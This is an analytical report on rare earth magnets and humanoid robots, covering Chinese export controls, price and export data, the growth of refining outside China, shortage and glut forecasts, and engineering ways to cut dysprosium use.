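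The April list covers magnets and magnetic powders as well as the metals, alloys and compounds, but not finished motors, actuators or other products with magnets inside. The announcement does not settle whether a rotor with magnets already glued on is covered. As the list is worded, a Chinese company can sell a complete robot joint abroad without a rare earth licence, but would need one to sell the joint's magnets separately. This gives foreign manufacturers a reason to buy motors from China instead of magnets. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that several carmakers were considering moving some motor production to China for this reason. If the October rules return, they would close part of this gap in the controls, because a foreign company would then need Chinese permission to re-export a joint.

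### Tesla and other robot makers

In April 2025, less than three weeks after the controls began, Musk said the controls had affected production of Optimus. China wanted assurance that the magnets would not be used for military purposes, and Tesla was negotiating for a licence, according to Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report.

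Tesla needed very little material. Musk had spoken of building about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025. At 3.25 kilograms of magnets per robot, they would need 16 tonnes of magnets, containing 285 kilograms of dysprosium. Even in May 2025, the worst month for exports, China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets, according to its customs data. Tesla lacked export permission, and could not have solved that problem by offering a higher price.

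Tesla did not build 5,000 robots that year, but the magnets are unlikely to be the main reason. *The Information* reported in October 2025 that the company had a stock of robot bodies without hands and forearms, which its engineers had trouble getting to work. Musk's statement is good evidence of a delay in the spring, but nobody outside Tesla can say how many weeks it lasted.

There is little evidence about other robot makers. Most of them are in China and need no export licence to buy a Chinese magnet. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, only about 5,500 of them from companies outside China. The magnets in those 5,500 would weigh about 18 tonnes. China exported 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States in August 2026 alone, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). World shipments of humanoids in the first half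 of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, so any shortage was too small or too brief to show in the total.

The controls may still have helped Chinese robot makers against their foreign competitors. A designer in Shenzhen can get a new magnet shape within days or weeks, while one in California who orders the same dysprosium magnet may have to wait two months longer for a licence. That delay matters to a hardware company that builds a new prototype every few months. But Chinese companies also have cheaper parts and more suppliers nearby, and the available sales figures do not separate the effect of the controls from these other advantages.

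### Why carmakers suffered more

The shortage stopped some car production within about two months. Suzuki halted its Swift line in Japan in late May 2025, and Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month. In early June CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, said several production lines in Europe had shut down. By its count, Chinese authorities had approved about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications suppliers had submitted since April.

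Cars are exposed to the controls in more places than robots. Almost any modern car has dozens of small motors and sensors with magnets, in the steering, seats, pumps and brakes, and an electric car also has drive motors. Different suppliers make these parts, each supplier must apply for its own licence, and one missing part can stop a line that builds hundreds of cars a day. Carmakers also keep small stocks to save money. The drive motors need the most heat-resistant magnets, which contain the most dysprosium and terbium, so carmakers have less scope to switch to magnets outside the controls.

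Robot makers in 2025 were building prototypes and small batches, so an engineer who couldn't get magnets could wait, take a motor from stock or buy a complete actuator from China. These options will offer less protection as production grows. A factory making a million humanoids a year, each with 30 or 40 motors, would be as vulnerable to a missing part as a car plant is now.

The car lines restarted once China began approving more applications, after talks with the United States in London in June 2025. Magnet exports rose from 1,238 tonnes in May to 3,188 in June, 5,577 in July and more than 6,000 in August. The acute shortage lasted about three months.

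### Exports since then

China's magnet exports reached record levels in the first half of 2026, according to *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026). China exported magnets freely to most of the world but held back shipments to the United States and, from January, to Japan. In July 2026, total exports were 3.6 percent lower than a year earlier. Exports to the United States were 512 tonnes in August, down 13 percent from a year earlier and 20 percent from July.

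These figures include magnets that need no licence because they contain no dysprosium or terbium. Exports could therefore reach a record total despite a shortage of the heat-resistant grades, if buyers had switched to magnets outside the controls. The customs data do not show whether this happened.

In the first half of 2026 China exported 30,483 tonnes of rare earth ores, metals and compounds, 6.4 percent less than a year before, but earned $308 million from them, 61 percent more, according to ANI's *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026). The average value per kilogram rose by 72 percent, from $5.90 to $10.10. Both values are far below the price of NdPr or dysprosium, so most of the tonnage must be cheap elements such as lanthanum and cerium, and a small shift towards the expensive ones could raise the average considerably. For January to October the fall in tonnage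 was larger, at 8.7 percent, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026).

### Prices inside and outside China

Export licensing pushed prices for heavy rare earths in Europe far above those in China. Argus, a price-reporting firm, put dysprosium oxide in Europe at about $850 per kilogram in early May 2025, three times the price a month earlier. Terbium oxide rose from $965 to about $3,000. In China, dysprosium oxide stayed below $250 because material that could not leave the country remained available to Chinese buyers.

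Robot makers could afford even the European price. A typical humanoid contains 57 grams of dysprosium, which takes about 65 grams of oxide to produce. That much oxide cost $56 in Europe and about $15 in China. The difference of around $40 is tiny compared with the $35,000 worth of parts in the robot. It matters far more to magnet makers outside China, because their Chinese competitors pay the lower price for one of their main ingredients.

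The price of NdPr oxide also rose, from an average of $55 per kilogram in 2024 to $120 in mid-2026. Exporters do not need a licence for NdPr, so licensing cannot explain the rise directly. Growing demand and Western price guarantees for new producers are more likely causes, though buyers worried about future controls may also have built up stocks. The increase adds about $70 to the cost of a humanoid. With dysprosium at its 2025 European peak price as well, the total increase would be about $110 per robot, or 0.3 percent of the cost of its parts.

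### The measures against Japan

In January 2026, during a dispute over Japanese statements about Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to anyone whose use of them would strengthen that military. On 24 February it barred all exports of such goods to 20 named Japanese entities and forbade companies in other countries to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to them, according to the text of the order in 网易's *商务部:将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026). On 29 June China added another 20 entities to the list, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, a government research institute (MOFCOM, 2026).

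The February list includes shipbuilding and aero-engine companies of the Mitsubishi Heavy Industries group and the aerospace business of Kawasaki Heavy Industries. Kawasaki also makes factory robots in a separate division. The order does not ban magnets for that division, but the official reviewing its application must be satisfied that none will reach the aerospace business.

Civilian trade has fallen as well. In July 2026 Japan received 111 tonnes of Chinese magnets, 52 percent less than a year earlier, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. In August it received 212 tonnes, compared with nearly 256 a year earlier. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that exports of rare earth compounds to Japan fell by 48 percent that month. Japan has the largest magnet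 industry outside China, and its factories need those compounds as raw material. Fanuc and Yaskawa, two of the world's biggest makers of industrial robots, are also based there. Neither the monthly figures nor the orders show whether these companies have faced shortages, and monthly shipments to one country can vary widely for ordinary reasons.

### What the Shenzhen summit settled

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where the United States wanted China to ease its curbs on rare earths. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but China's official account of the talks did not mention rare earths or the trade truce. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters report, says that rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. This seems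 to conflict with the record magnet exports of early 2026, unless that statement covers only shipments to the United States or the seven controlled elements.

Negotiators expected to extend the truce when the two presidents meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned not to carry out its side of a promise all at once. Short extensions fit that approach because they keep exports moving while leaving China able to bring back the October rules within weeks. A robot maker planning a factory has to allow for the rules' return.

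### Controls on the robots themselves

In 2026 both governments began to restrict trade in robots as well as in the metals. On 28 July the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). China threatened to retaliate, and rare earths are among the means it could use (Stan, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, 2026). The ban protects American robot makers from Chinese competition at home, but they will depend more on getting Chinese magnets or joints if they are to build the robots that Americans can no longer import.

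On 30 November China announced that some legged robots would need export licences from 29 December. 吴 (2026), in *商务部、海关总署：对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制*, gives the official text. The rules cover walking robots that meet any one of several criteria, such as a weight of at least 80 kilograms with the battery, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour or a range of 15 kilometres. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined into a machine that the rules cover, so most humanoids can still be exported without a licence.

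The new rules cover a robot joint only if it exceeds 200 newton-metres of torque, exceeds 100 newton-metres per kilogram, and is specially designed for one of the controlled robots. The knee actuator of the NING humanoid produces 150 newton-metres, so the rules would not cover it. Foreign companies can therefore keep buying Chinese joints for humanoids, which remains the simplest way to avoid the magnet licences.

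The controls on software and know-how are much wider, because they apply to legged robots of every type. They cover operating systems, simulators, systems for training AI models, and design knowledge for arms, hands and flexible joints, but exempt motion control in basic research. The ministry justified the controls by saying that such items have military uses in reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). Shares in Unitree, a large Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, fell by as much as 9.2 percent, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026).

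### The shortage of 2010 and 2011

China had restricted rare earth exports once before, in 2010, when it cut its export quota by about 40 percent, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. That September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, and Japanese traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. China denied ordering an embargo. The export price of neodymium oxide rose from about $30 per kilogram in early 2010 to more than $300 in mid-2011, and that of dysprosium oxide rose from under $200 to more than $2,000. Chinese manufacturers paid much less, as they did for dysprosium in 2025.

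Buyers adapted faster than most people expected. Glass polishers recycled their cerium, and oil refiners used catalysts with less lanthanum. Magnet makers used less dysprosium by adopting grain-boundary diffusion and lower grades. Smugglers took large amounts of rare earths out of China, and some foreign manufacturers moved to China. By 2012 exporters were using only about half of their quota. Prices had been falling since the summer of 2011, three years before the World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas, so the ruling cannot have ended the shortage.

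The fall in prices ruined Molycorp, the most ambitious new producer. The American company had raised money on the stock market in 2010 and spent more than a billion dollars rebuilding the Mountain Pass mine and its separation plant. The plant had technical problems, and by the time it was running, the high prices that justified it were gone. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in June 2015 with about $1.7 billion in debt. The Australian company Lynas survived with the help of $250 million from a Japanese government agency and a trading house, which wanted a supplier outside China and were willing to wait for repayment.

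The political scientist Eugene Gholz argued in a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations that the episode showed how weak China's leverage was. The shortage was brief, Japan made few lasting concessions, and customers found substitutes, which on this view they soon do when a country withholds a material.

The opposite reading is that customers did not learn to do without Chinese magnets after the earlier restrictions. China made about half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005 and 94 percent in 2024. Japan reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from around 90 percent to around 60 percent, but most other countries went back to buying the cheapest material. When China restricted exports again in 2025, car production lines stopped within two months.

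Both readings are correct, but over different periods. Scarcity passed within a couple of years because users can economise quickly, but this also lowered the prices that new mines and refineries depended on to survive. A robot maker would therefore be rash to assume that a shortage will last for a decade or that high prices alone will create a second source of supply.

The controls of 2025 are also harder to evade than the old quotas. A quota limits total tonnage, so any buyer willing to pay enough can get some, whereas a licence lets the ministry choose the customer. That is why magnets could flow freely to most countries in 2026 but not to Japan or the United States. In 2010 foreign companies could avoid the quotas by buying finished magnets, but those now need a licence if they contain heavy rare earths. Companies can still avoid the controls by buying finished motors, but this moves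 more of the manufacturing to China. A robot company trying to reduce its dependence on China would get roughly half its robot's mass from there if it bought Chinese joints.

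## How fast can rare earth and magnet production grow?

World demand for the four magnet metals has grown by about 8 percent a year since 2015, and supply has kept pace. S&P Global expects refineries outside China to grow five times as fast until 2030, but they start from such a small base that they would mostly take market share from Chinese ones. A magnet factory can be built in about two years, while a new mine takes about eight. If demand for robots rose suddenly, mines and refineries would probably limit production for longer than magnet factories would.

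### The record since 2000

The fastest sustained growth was in China. *Dynamic neodymium stocks and flows analysis in China* (2021) finds that Chinese demand for neodymium in finished products rose more than twentyfold between 2000 and 2017, or about 19 percent a year, which means it doubled every four years. Official neodymium production only doubled over the same period, which the study takes as a sign of illegal mining. The world as a whole could hardly match this rate, because China started from a low base and illegal miners skipped the permits and waste treatment that take years elsewhere.

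The IEA reports that global demand for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium has doubled since 2015. It expects demand to grow by another third between 2024 and 2030, or about 5 percent a year.

At 8 percent annual growth, the industry would add about 7,400 tonnes of NdPr metal in the first year, enough for 8 million humanoids. If robot makers bought every additional tonne, they would have enough for 100 million robots a year after nine years. If other buyers' demand kept growing by 5 percent a year, reaching that number would take about fourteen years.

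Sales of a product can grow very quickly for years before they strain the supply of magnets. Sales of electric cars rose by about 50 percent a year, from 300,000 in 2014 to more than 17 million in 2024. Over roughly the same period, their motors' share of demand for magnet rare earths rose from less than 1 percent to 9 percent, so suppliers had a decade to adjust. Humanoids now account for a smaller share of demand than electric cars did in 2015.

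### Refining outside China to 2030

S&P Global projects that refineries outside China will produce 46,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2030, up from 8,000 in 2025. The projection leaves out Russia, North Korea and plants that Chinese companies control.

| Year | Announced capacity (tonnes of oxide) | Expected output (tonnes of oxide) | Output as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
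| 2026 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| 2027 | 38,000 | 17,000 | 45% |
| 2028 | 58,000 | 27,000 | 47% |
| 2029 | 61,000 | 38,000 | 62% |
| 2030 | 64,000 | 46,000 | 72% |

The yearly growth rate over the five years is

(46 ÷ 8)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 42 percent

which means that output doubles every two years. Growth is fastest in 2028, at 59 percent, and slows to 21 percent in 2030 as fewer new plants open.

Companies plan to have more than twice as much capacity in 2028 as S&P Global expects them to use. S&P Global attributes the gap to slow commissioning and a shortage of feedstock, the mixed rare earths that a refinery separates. A new plant's full capacity counts from the day it opens, but operators may need years to reach that output. The feedstock shortage is harder to explain, because S&P Global also projects that mines outside China could supply 65,000 tonnes of NdPr in 2028. That is probably what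 the mines could produce if they all opened on time.

S&P Global calls the report a draft and asks the industry for corrections. The report gives an average utilisation of about 74 percent through 2030, but its yearly figures average 57 percent. Its cost analysis for 2028 assumes that companies keep to their announced timetables, which rare earth companies often fail to do.

The IEA forecasts slower growth. It expects refineries outside China and Myanmar to produce less than 40,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2035, measured as metal. That is about the amount of metal in the 46,000 tonnes of oxide that S&P Global forecasts for 2030. Reaching this output in 2035 would take growth of 19 percent a year, compared with 42 percent a year to reach it in 2030.

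Even on the faster schedule, world supply would grow at a rate far below 42 percent. S&P Global expects world demand for NdPr oxide to rise by 35,000 tonnes between 2025 and 2030. Refineries outside China would add 38,000 tonnes, so they could meet all the new demand even if Chinese output did not grow. The additional oxide would be enough for about 35 million humanoids a year if none of it went to other uses.

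### What sets the pace

A company first has to drill the deposit, measure what it contains and run samples through a pilot plant, because each ore needs its own treatment. This physical work takes a few years. The company also needs permits, which tend to take longer for rare earths because many of the ores contain thorium and uranium.

Raising money can be one of the slowest steps in opening a mine. The IEA describes a circular problem in which lenders want to see signed customers before they fund a mine, while customers want to test the product before they sign. Many of the companies are small and have no other income in the meantime. The owners of Nolans, an Australian project, needed nearly two decades to reach a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money to build. New mines take about eight years on average, according to the IEA. Drilling and pilot tests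 cannot account for so long a delay at Nolans.

Separation plants are slow to start up because pure products come out only after the long chain of solvent baths has filled with metal and stabilized. Suppose the dysprosium part of a chain holds 10 tonnes of the metal in normal operation, and the ore supplies 1 tonne a week. The operator then waits at least ten weeks for the first pure dysprosium, and a serious fault can mean starting again. Filling the chain explains a delay of months, but the years that some plants have needed seem to come from faulty designs, inexperienced staff and changes of plan.

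MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, spent years getting its separation plant to work properly, and its chief executive called the process extremely arduous, according to 吴, which summarises a Reuters report. The same report describes two other delays. USA Rare Earth worked for more than five years before switching to solvent extraction. Ucore, which has a new version of that method, planned to start refining in 2025 but now expects partial production in 2027 at the earliest. It blames changing requirements from the US Defense Department, one of its backers.

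Few companies outside China know how to turn rare earth oxide into metal, so a new magnet factory may have no metal supplier. The chemistry is quick, but builders may wait several years for electrolysis cells, alloy casters and magnet presses, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. More capacity to make this equipment could shorten the wait, but equipment makers won't expand until they have orders.

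Magnet factories are quicker to build than mines. USA Rare Earth is spending $1.2 billion on a metal and magnet plant in South Carolina, and aims to have the capacity to make 6,400 tonnes of magnets a year by 2028. According to *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply* (Gibson, 2026), Giastar Magnet is building a single plant in China to make 100,000 tonnes a year. That is between a third and a half of current world magnet production, and enough for about 31 million humanoids.

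Customers then have to approve the magnets. Carmakers need to know that a magnet will survive years of heat, vibration and damp, and some of those tests can't be sped up much without becoming less reliable. General Motors ordered magnets from MP Materials in 2021 and began receiving magnets made from MP's own refined metal in September 2026, as Gulf Times' *China's rare earths dominance overshadows Trump's talks with Xi* (2026) reports. Most of those five years went into building the supply chain, so the gap is a poor guide to how long testing takes. Robot makers may be less demanding, since they change their designs often and a failed joint is usually less dangerous than a failed car part.

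The physical work probably takes several years for a new mine and refinery, and less for an expansion of an existing site. Much of the recent growth has come from existing sites. American output of neodymium and praseodymium has more than tripled since January 2025, which is too little time to develop a new mine. Most of the delay beyond the physical work comes from permits and finance, and a government or a very rich buyer could shorten both.

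Money alone should not be a serious obstacle if robots sell well. The IEA estimates that non-Chinese suppliers would need about $60 billion of investment over ten years to meet all demand outside China, which would require roughly 50,000 tonnes of additional magnet metals a year. Supplying 100 million humanoids a year would take twice as much metal, which suggests an investment of around $120 billion. Bank of America projects that the parts for one robot will cost $17,000 in 2030, so the parts for 100 million would cost $1.7 trillion a year.

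### The balance problem

Rare earths are mined together, in proportions set by the ore. A miner who wants more dysprosium has to dig up everything that comes with it, much of which has little value. The IEA calls this the "basket problem", and it resembles the link between cobalt and copper.

Mines produce 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide a year, and the heavy rare earths supplied in 2024 were equivalent to about 5,500 tonnes of dysprosium oxide. That is about 71 tonnes of mixed oxide for each tonne of dysprosium-equivalent oxide. The ratio would be 50 for an ore with 2 percent heavy rare earths and 100 for an ore with 1 percent.

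A hundred million humanoids a year would need 5,700 tonnes of dysprosium, or 6,600 tonnes as oxide. At the present mix, this requires

6,600 × 71 ≈ 470,000 tonnes

of additional mixed oxide a year. Total mine output would have to more than double.

Producers would sell most of the neodymium and praseodymium in that ore. The two would make up a fifth of the total, or about 94,000 tonnes of oxide, and the robots need 107,000 tonnes. But cerium and lanthanum would make up nearly half, or around 230,000 tonnes. They are used mainly in catalysts, glass and ceramics, and demand for those would not grow just because people bought more robots.

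Miners can store the unwanted cerium or leave it in the waste, so the surplus does not stop production. But sales of the magnet metals must then cover the whole cost of the mine. If mining and leaching cost $10 per kilogram of mixed oxide, NdPr makes up a fifth of it, and nothing else sells, the feedstock costs $50 per kilogram of NdPr. S&P Global expects feedstock costs in 2028 to range from about $15 to more than $100 per kilogram of NdPr oxide, depending partly on how much of the other material is worth selling. Even at the upper end, the feedstock for one humanoid would cost only a little over $100.

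Mining different deposits increases dysprosium supply more than mining more of the same ore. If the additional ore contained 5 percent heavy rare earths, 130,000 tonnes of mixed oxide would supply the same 100 million robots, though they would then need NdPr from elsewhere. Clays are the most likely source, with deposits in Brazil, Laos, Malaysia and Madagascar. However, the IEA considers large-scale expansion less certain for clay mining than for other kinds of mining, and clays often have lower grades and recovery rates. Another source is xenotime, a phosphate mineral rich in heavy rare earths, which occurs in high concentrations at Pitinga in Brazil and Lofdal in Namibia.

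### The main projects

The largest projects outside China still focus on light rare earths. The table combines plans that the IEA and S&P Global describe. The IEA's figures for 2035 are for output beyond today's, and those for mines and refineries cover all rare earths, measured as metal.

| Company | Mining and refining | Magnets |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials | 11,000 t more from the Mountain Pass mine and 5,250 t more from its refinery by 2035 | Two American plants making 7,000 t a year by 2035 |
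| Lynas | 21,300 t more from its Australian mine and 17,200 t more from its Malaysian refinery by 2035 | None listed |
| Energy Fuels | Heavy rare earth plant under construction in Utah | Bought the German magnet maker Vacuumschmelze for $1.9 billion |
| USA Rare Earth | Bought the Serra Verde clay mine in Brazil | 6,400 t of capacity in South Carolina by 2028 |
| Carester | Caremag plant in France, due to start in late 2026 | None listed |

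Caremag is the only one of these projects for which S&P Global gives planned heavy rare earth output in tonnes. The plant should produce 500 tonnes of dysprosium oxide, 100 tonnes of terbium oxide and 800 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year. Its heavy rare earths would be equivalent to about 645 tonnes of dysprosium, enough for 11 million humanoids, but its NdPr would be enough for only 750,000. The plant could add 14 percent to the world's heavy rare earth supply if Caremag can get enough suitable feedstock. USA Rare Earth has bought 13.6 percent of Carester and with it the right to buy some of the plant's output.

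Serra Verde's clay is also a source of dysprosium. SMM's *Rare Earth Magnet Market to Triple by 2035 Amid Energy Transition Challenges* gives planned production of 5,000 tonnes of total rare earth oxides a year, rising to 6,500 tonnes by 2027. If 3 percent of that were dysprosium, a generous assumption, the mine would supply enough for about 3 million humanoids a year.

Newer mines will add more light rare earths. The Longonjo mine in Angola should open in early 2027 and produce 20,000 tonnes of mixed rare earth carbonate a year, according to S&P Global. A second phase could double that, to about 5 percent of current world production.

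The United States shows how much harder the later steps are. In September 2026 it could meet 42 percent of its demand for the two most common magnet metals, but it processed hardly any heavy rare earths. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as U.S. industry struggles* (2026) reports that American demand for the most common type of rare earth magnet was 48,000 tonnes in 2025, while domestic supply was 300 tonnes, less than 1 percent of that. That supply would have been enough for about 92,000 humanoids. American companies expected to have 5,000 tonnes of yearly capacity by the end of 2026, enough for 1.5 million humanoids a year.

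American defence contractors are supposed to stop buying Chinese rare earths and magnets on 1 January 2027. The government has routinely granted exemptions from earlier limits, and it will probably have to grant more. *Trump's minerals push has yet to loosen China's grip* (Smith, 2026) reports that many American mining projects remain years from production despite billions of dollars of federal investment.

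### Subsidies and the price floor

Governments have tried to prevent a repeat of Molycorp's bankruptcy, which followed a collapse in prices. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, promised to buy magnets for ten years and guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for its NdPr. The guarantee costs the government nothing at the mid-2026 market price of $120, but if the price fell to its 2024 average of $55, the government would pay the $55 difference on each kilogram, or $55 million for every thousand tonnes.

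The guaranteed price is well above the $75 to $80 per kilogram that most producers outside China need, so a lower floor might have been enough to get the plants built. But the market price was only about $74 in December 2025, so even an efficient new producer could not have relied on it.

S&P Global's *Funding boom could cause longer-term 'glut,' analysts say* (2026) lists support for other companies, with a proposed $1.6 billion in federal funding for USA Rare Earth and $565 million for Serra Verde from a US government development bank.

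In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 agreed that by 2030 no single supplier outside the G7 and its partner countries should provide 60 percent or more of their imports of rare earths and permanent magnets. This target looks achievable for NdPr oxide. S&P Global expects the G7 countries and Australia to need about 34,000 tonnes in 2030, less than the 46,000 tonnes that refineries outside China should produce.

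The target will be harder to meet for magnets. The IEA expects companies outside China to make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035 from the new and expanded plants announced so far, while 34,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide is enough for about 100,000 tonnes of finished magnets. A country could also meet the target on paper by importing motors, if customs officials do not count the magnets inside them.

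### Shortage or glut?

Analysts disagree about whether there will be too few rare earth magnets or too many. Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts continuing shortages, according to Lorinc's *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand*. It expects demand for the main rare earths to grow about 7 percent a year through 2030 and output from non-Chinese producers to more than quadruple, raising NdPr supply by 41 percent. But five years of 7 percent growth also comes to about 40 percent. If both figures start in 2025, supply keeps up with demand, and any shortage must carry over from one that already exists. Bloomberg Intelligence also notes that buyers have already reserved much of the new output, so a latecomer such as a robot start-up could struggle to get any.

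S&P Global expects demand outside China to exceed output outside China by 25,000 tonnes in 2028. China can fill that gap with exports, as it does now, so the figure is better read as a measure of dependence on China. There would be a shortage only if China withheld the material.

In September 2026 the market research firm IDTechEx warned that the magnet industry could end up with too much capacity. According to Gibson, the firm expects magnet demand to grow only 1.5 times in ten years, even with humanoids, wind turbines and data centres driving much of the growth. Factories are expanding faster, both in China and elsewhere, and by 2037 they would use only 59 percent of their capacity. Prices could then fall too low for the new producers outside China to make a profit.

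The glut would help robot makers at first. If the world now makes 210,000 to 320,000 tonnes of magnets a year, the idle factories in 2037 could make another 220,000 to 330,000. That would be enough for 70 to 100 million humanoids a year on top of those already in the forecast, if miners and refiners could supply the metal. But if the glut drove the newer companies out of business, robot makers would again depend on China.

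Jack Baxter of Bloomberg Intelligence, one of the two analysts behind the shortage forecast, also thinks the United States could soon have a surplus of magnets. Companies there have announced about 32,000 tonnes of yearly capacity, and Baxter estimates demand at around 40,000 tonnes. The two views are compatible because a country can have more magnet factories than it needs and still lack the oxide to run them.

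Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute thinks that American demand will be only 13,000 to 20,000 tonnes and that many of the companies will fail. The demand estimates probably differ because they count different things. S&P Global's estimate of the NdPr in all products sold in the United States corresponds to about 43,000 tonnes of magnets, close to Baxter's figure, but many of those magnets arrive inside imported goods. Magnet factories can sell only to motor manufacturers, and Lifton's figure may be closer to what American motor manufacturers would buy. If so, the planned factories would have 12,000 to 19,000 tonnes to spare, enough for roughly 4 to 6 million humanoids a year. The American ban on new foreign-made robots could create some of the missing demand if manufacturers build the joints in the United States.

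Executives in the industry are less worried about a glut. Mark Chalmers of Energy Fuels told S&P Global that robots, drones and data centres are sources of demand that hardly existed during the previous boom. Chalmers has an obvious interest in saying so, but the glut forecasts do depend on moderate growth in robotics. Bank of America forecasts 10 million humanoids in 2035, which would take only a tenth of the NdPr the world used in 2025. The glut forecasts could accommodate that many fairly easily, but not 100 million a year.

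Forecasts of shortage have a poor record so far. Around 2020 Adamas Intelligence predicted shortages of neodymium, praseodymium and dysprosium oxide from 2022 onward, leading to a magnet shortfall of 48,000 tonnes a year by 2030. Prices rose to two to four times their 2019 level in early 2022, but had fallen back by 2024. The IEA concludes that supply grew faster than demand over the past decade.

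Oxford Economics' *Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare-earth magnet prices* (2026) takes a middle position, forecasting that prices will rise gradually until 2035 and that a more expensive Western market will develop alongside the Chinese one. This seems the most likely outcome as long as governments keep paying for the new plants. Carmakers and robot makers outside China could then face high prices and tight supplies of Western magnets while Chinese factories stand partly idle. Dysprosium and terbium are the most likely exceptions to any glut, because the planned mines would produce so little of them and more magnet factories would not increase their supply.

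## Can robots be built with fewer rare earths, or none?

Robot makers could eliminate dysprosium and terbium by switching to magnets that carmakers already use. They could also cut NdPr use by perhaps nine-tenths if they accepted heavier and slower joints. Removing the last tenth is much harder, because weak magnets work poorly in small hand motors and motors without magnets run hot when the robot holds a pose.

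### Less dysprosium in the same magnet

Dysprosium does most of its useful work at the surfaces of a magnet's grains, where reversal usually starts. Fischbacher and colleagues give the opposing field that would reverse a small, perfect grain:

H = 2K / (μ₀Ms)

Here K is the energy per unit of volume that holds the magnetisation along its axis, and Ms is the magnetisation. A defect at the grain's surface where K is zero can lower this field to a quarter of its value, and once the magnetisation reverses at the surface, the rest of the grain tends to reverse too. Dysprosium raises K, so a thin layer of it at the surface protects the weak spot, while dysprosium in the middle of the grain mostly weakens the magnet.

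For grain-boundary diffusion, the manufacturer coats a finished magnet with a dysprosium or terbium compound and heats it to around 900°C for several hours. The neodymium-rich layer between the grains melts and carries the metal inwards. The grains stay solid and absorb it only in an outer shell. In a grain 5 micrometres across, a shell a quarter of a micrometre thick makes up

1 − (4.5 ÷ 5)³ ≈ 27 percent

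of the volume. If only the shell contained dysprosium, the magnet would need about a quarter as much as before. The saving in practice is usually smaller, because the metal collects near the outside of the magnet and penetrates only a few millimetres. The estimate of half or more that Alden takes from the Department of Energy is therefore plausible. Robot joints are well suited to the treatment, since their magnets are thin, and many manufacturers already sell treated magnets.

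Making the grains smaller also raises coercivity, because small grains have fewer defects and weaker opposing fields at their corners. Ordinary sintered magnets have grains several micrometres across. Smaller grains require finer powder, which oxidises easily and can catch fire, so manufacturers have to handle it without air. Hot deformation avoids this problem. The manufacturer cools molten alloy so fast that the grains are far smaller than a micrometre, then presses it while hot to flatten the grains and line them up.

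Honda and Daido Steel used hot-deformed magnets without heavy rare earths in the 2017 Freed hybrid, and described this as the material's first use in a production hybrid or electric car (Brooke, 2016, *Honda's new e-motor slashes expensive rare-earth content*). Such magnets can reach a coercivity of about 2.06 tesla, just above the 2.0 tesla that the SH grade requires. In August 2025 the Japanese company Proterial announced two sintered magnets without heavy rare earths for car motors (*Proterial Develops High-Performance NdFeB Magnets Without Heavy Rare Earth for EV Motors*, 2025). One is named NMX-F1SH-HF, which suggests that it is also an SH grade.

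If Alden is right that robots use H and SH magnets, robot makers could avoid dysprosium and terbium. That would remove the metals most likely to run short, and the magnets would no longer need a Chinese export licence. NdPr would replace the dysprosium, so a robot with 3.25 kilograms of magnet would contain about 0.98 kilograms of NdPr instead of 0.92. Avoiding these metals is harder in cars. Fischbacher and colleagues note that magnets with around 10 percent dysprosium keep more than 1 tesla of coercivity at 177°C, a temperature that robot joints probably never reach.

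### More gearing and smaller motors

A joint's torque is the motor's torque multiplied by the gear ratio, so a smaller motor with more gearing can move the same load. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Berkeley Humanoid*, describe a small research robot in enough detail to show what this would save. All its actuators have 9 to 1 gears. The largest weighs 1,011 grams and reaches 81.1 newton-metres, while the smallest weighs 251 grams and reaches 9.7. Before the gears, the motors produce about 9.0 and 1.08 newton-metres. The small motor could therefore drive the large joint with a ratio of

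81.1 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 75 to 1

if the gears had no friction. The table compares the two ways of driving that joint.

| | Large motor, 9 to 1 | Small motor, 75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak torque at the joint | 81 Nm | 81 Nm |
| Sustained torque at the joint | 34 Nm | 38 Nm |
| Top speed of the joint | 27.9 rad/s | 10.0 rad/s |
| Rotor inertia felt at the joint | 0.012 kg·m² | 0.035 kg·m² |

The published inertias and diameters suggest that the small rotor weighs about a fifth as much as the large one. Its magnets are probably lighter by the same proportion, but with the small rotor the joint turns at only a third of the speed.

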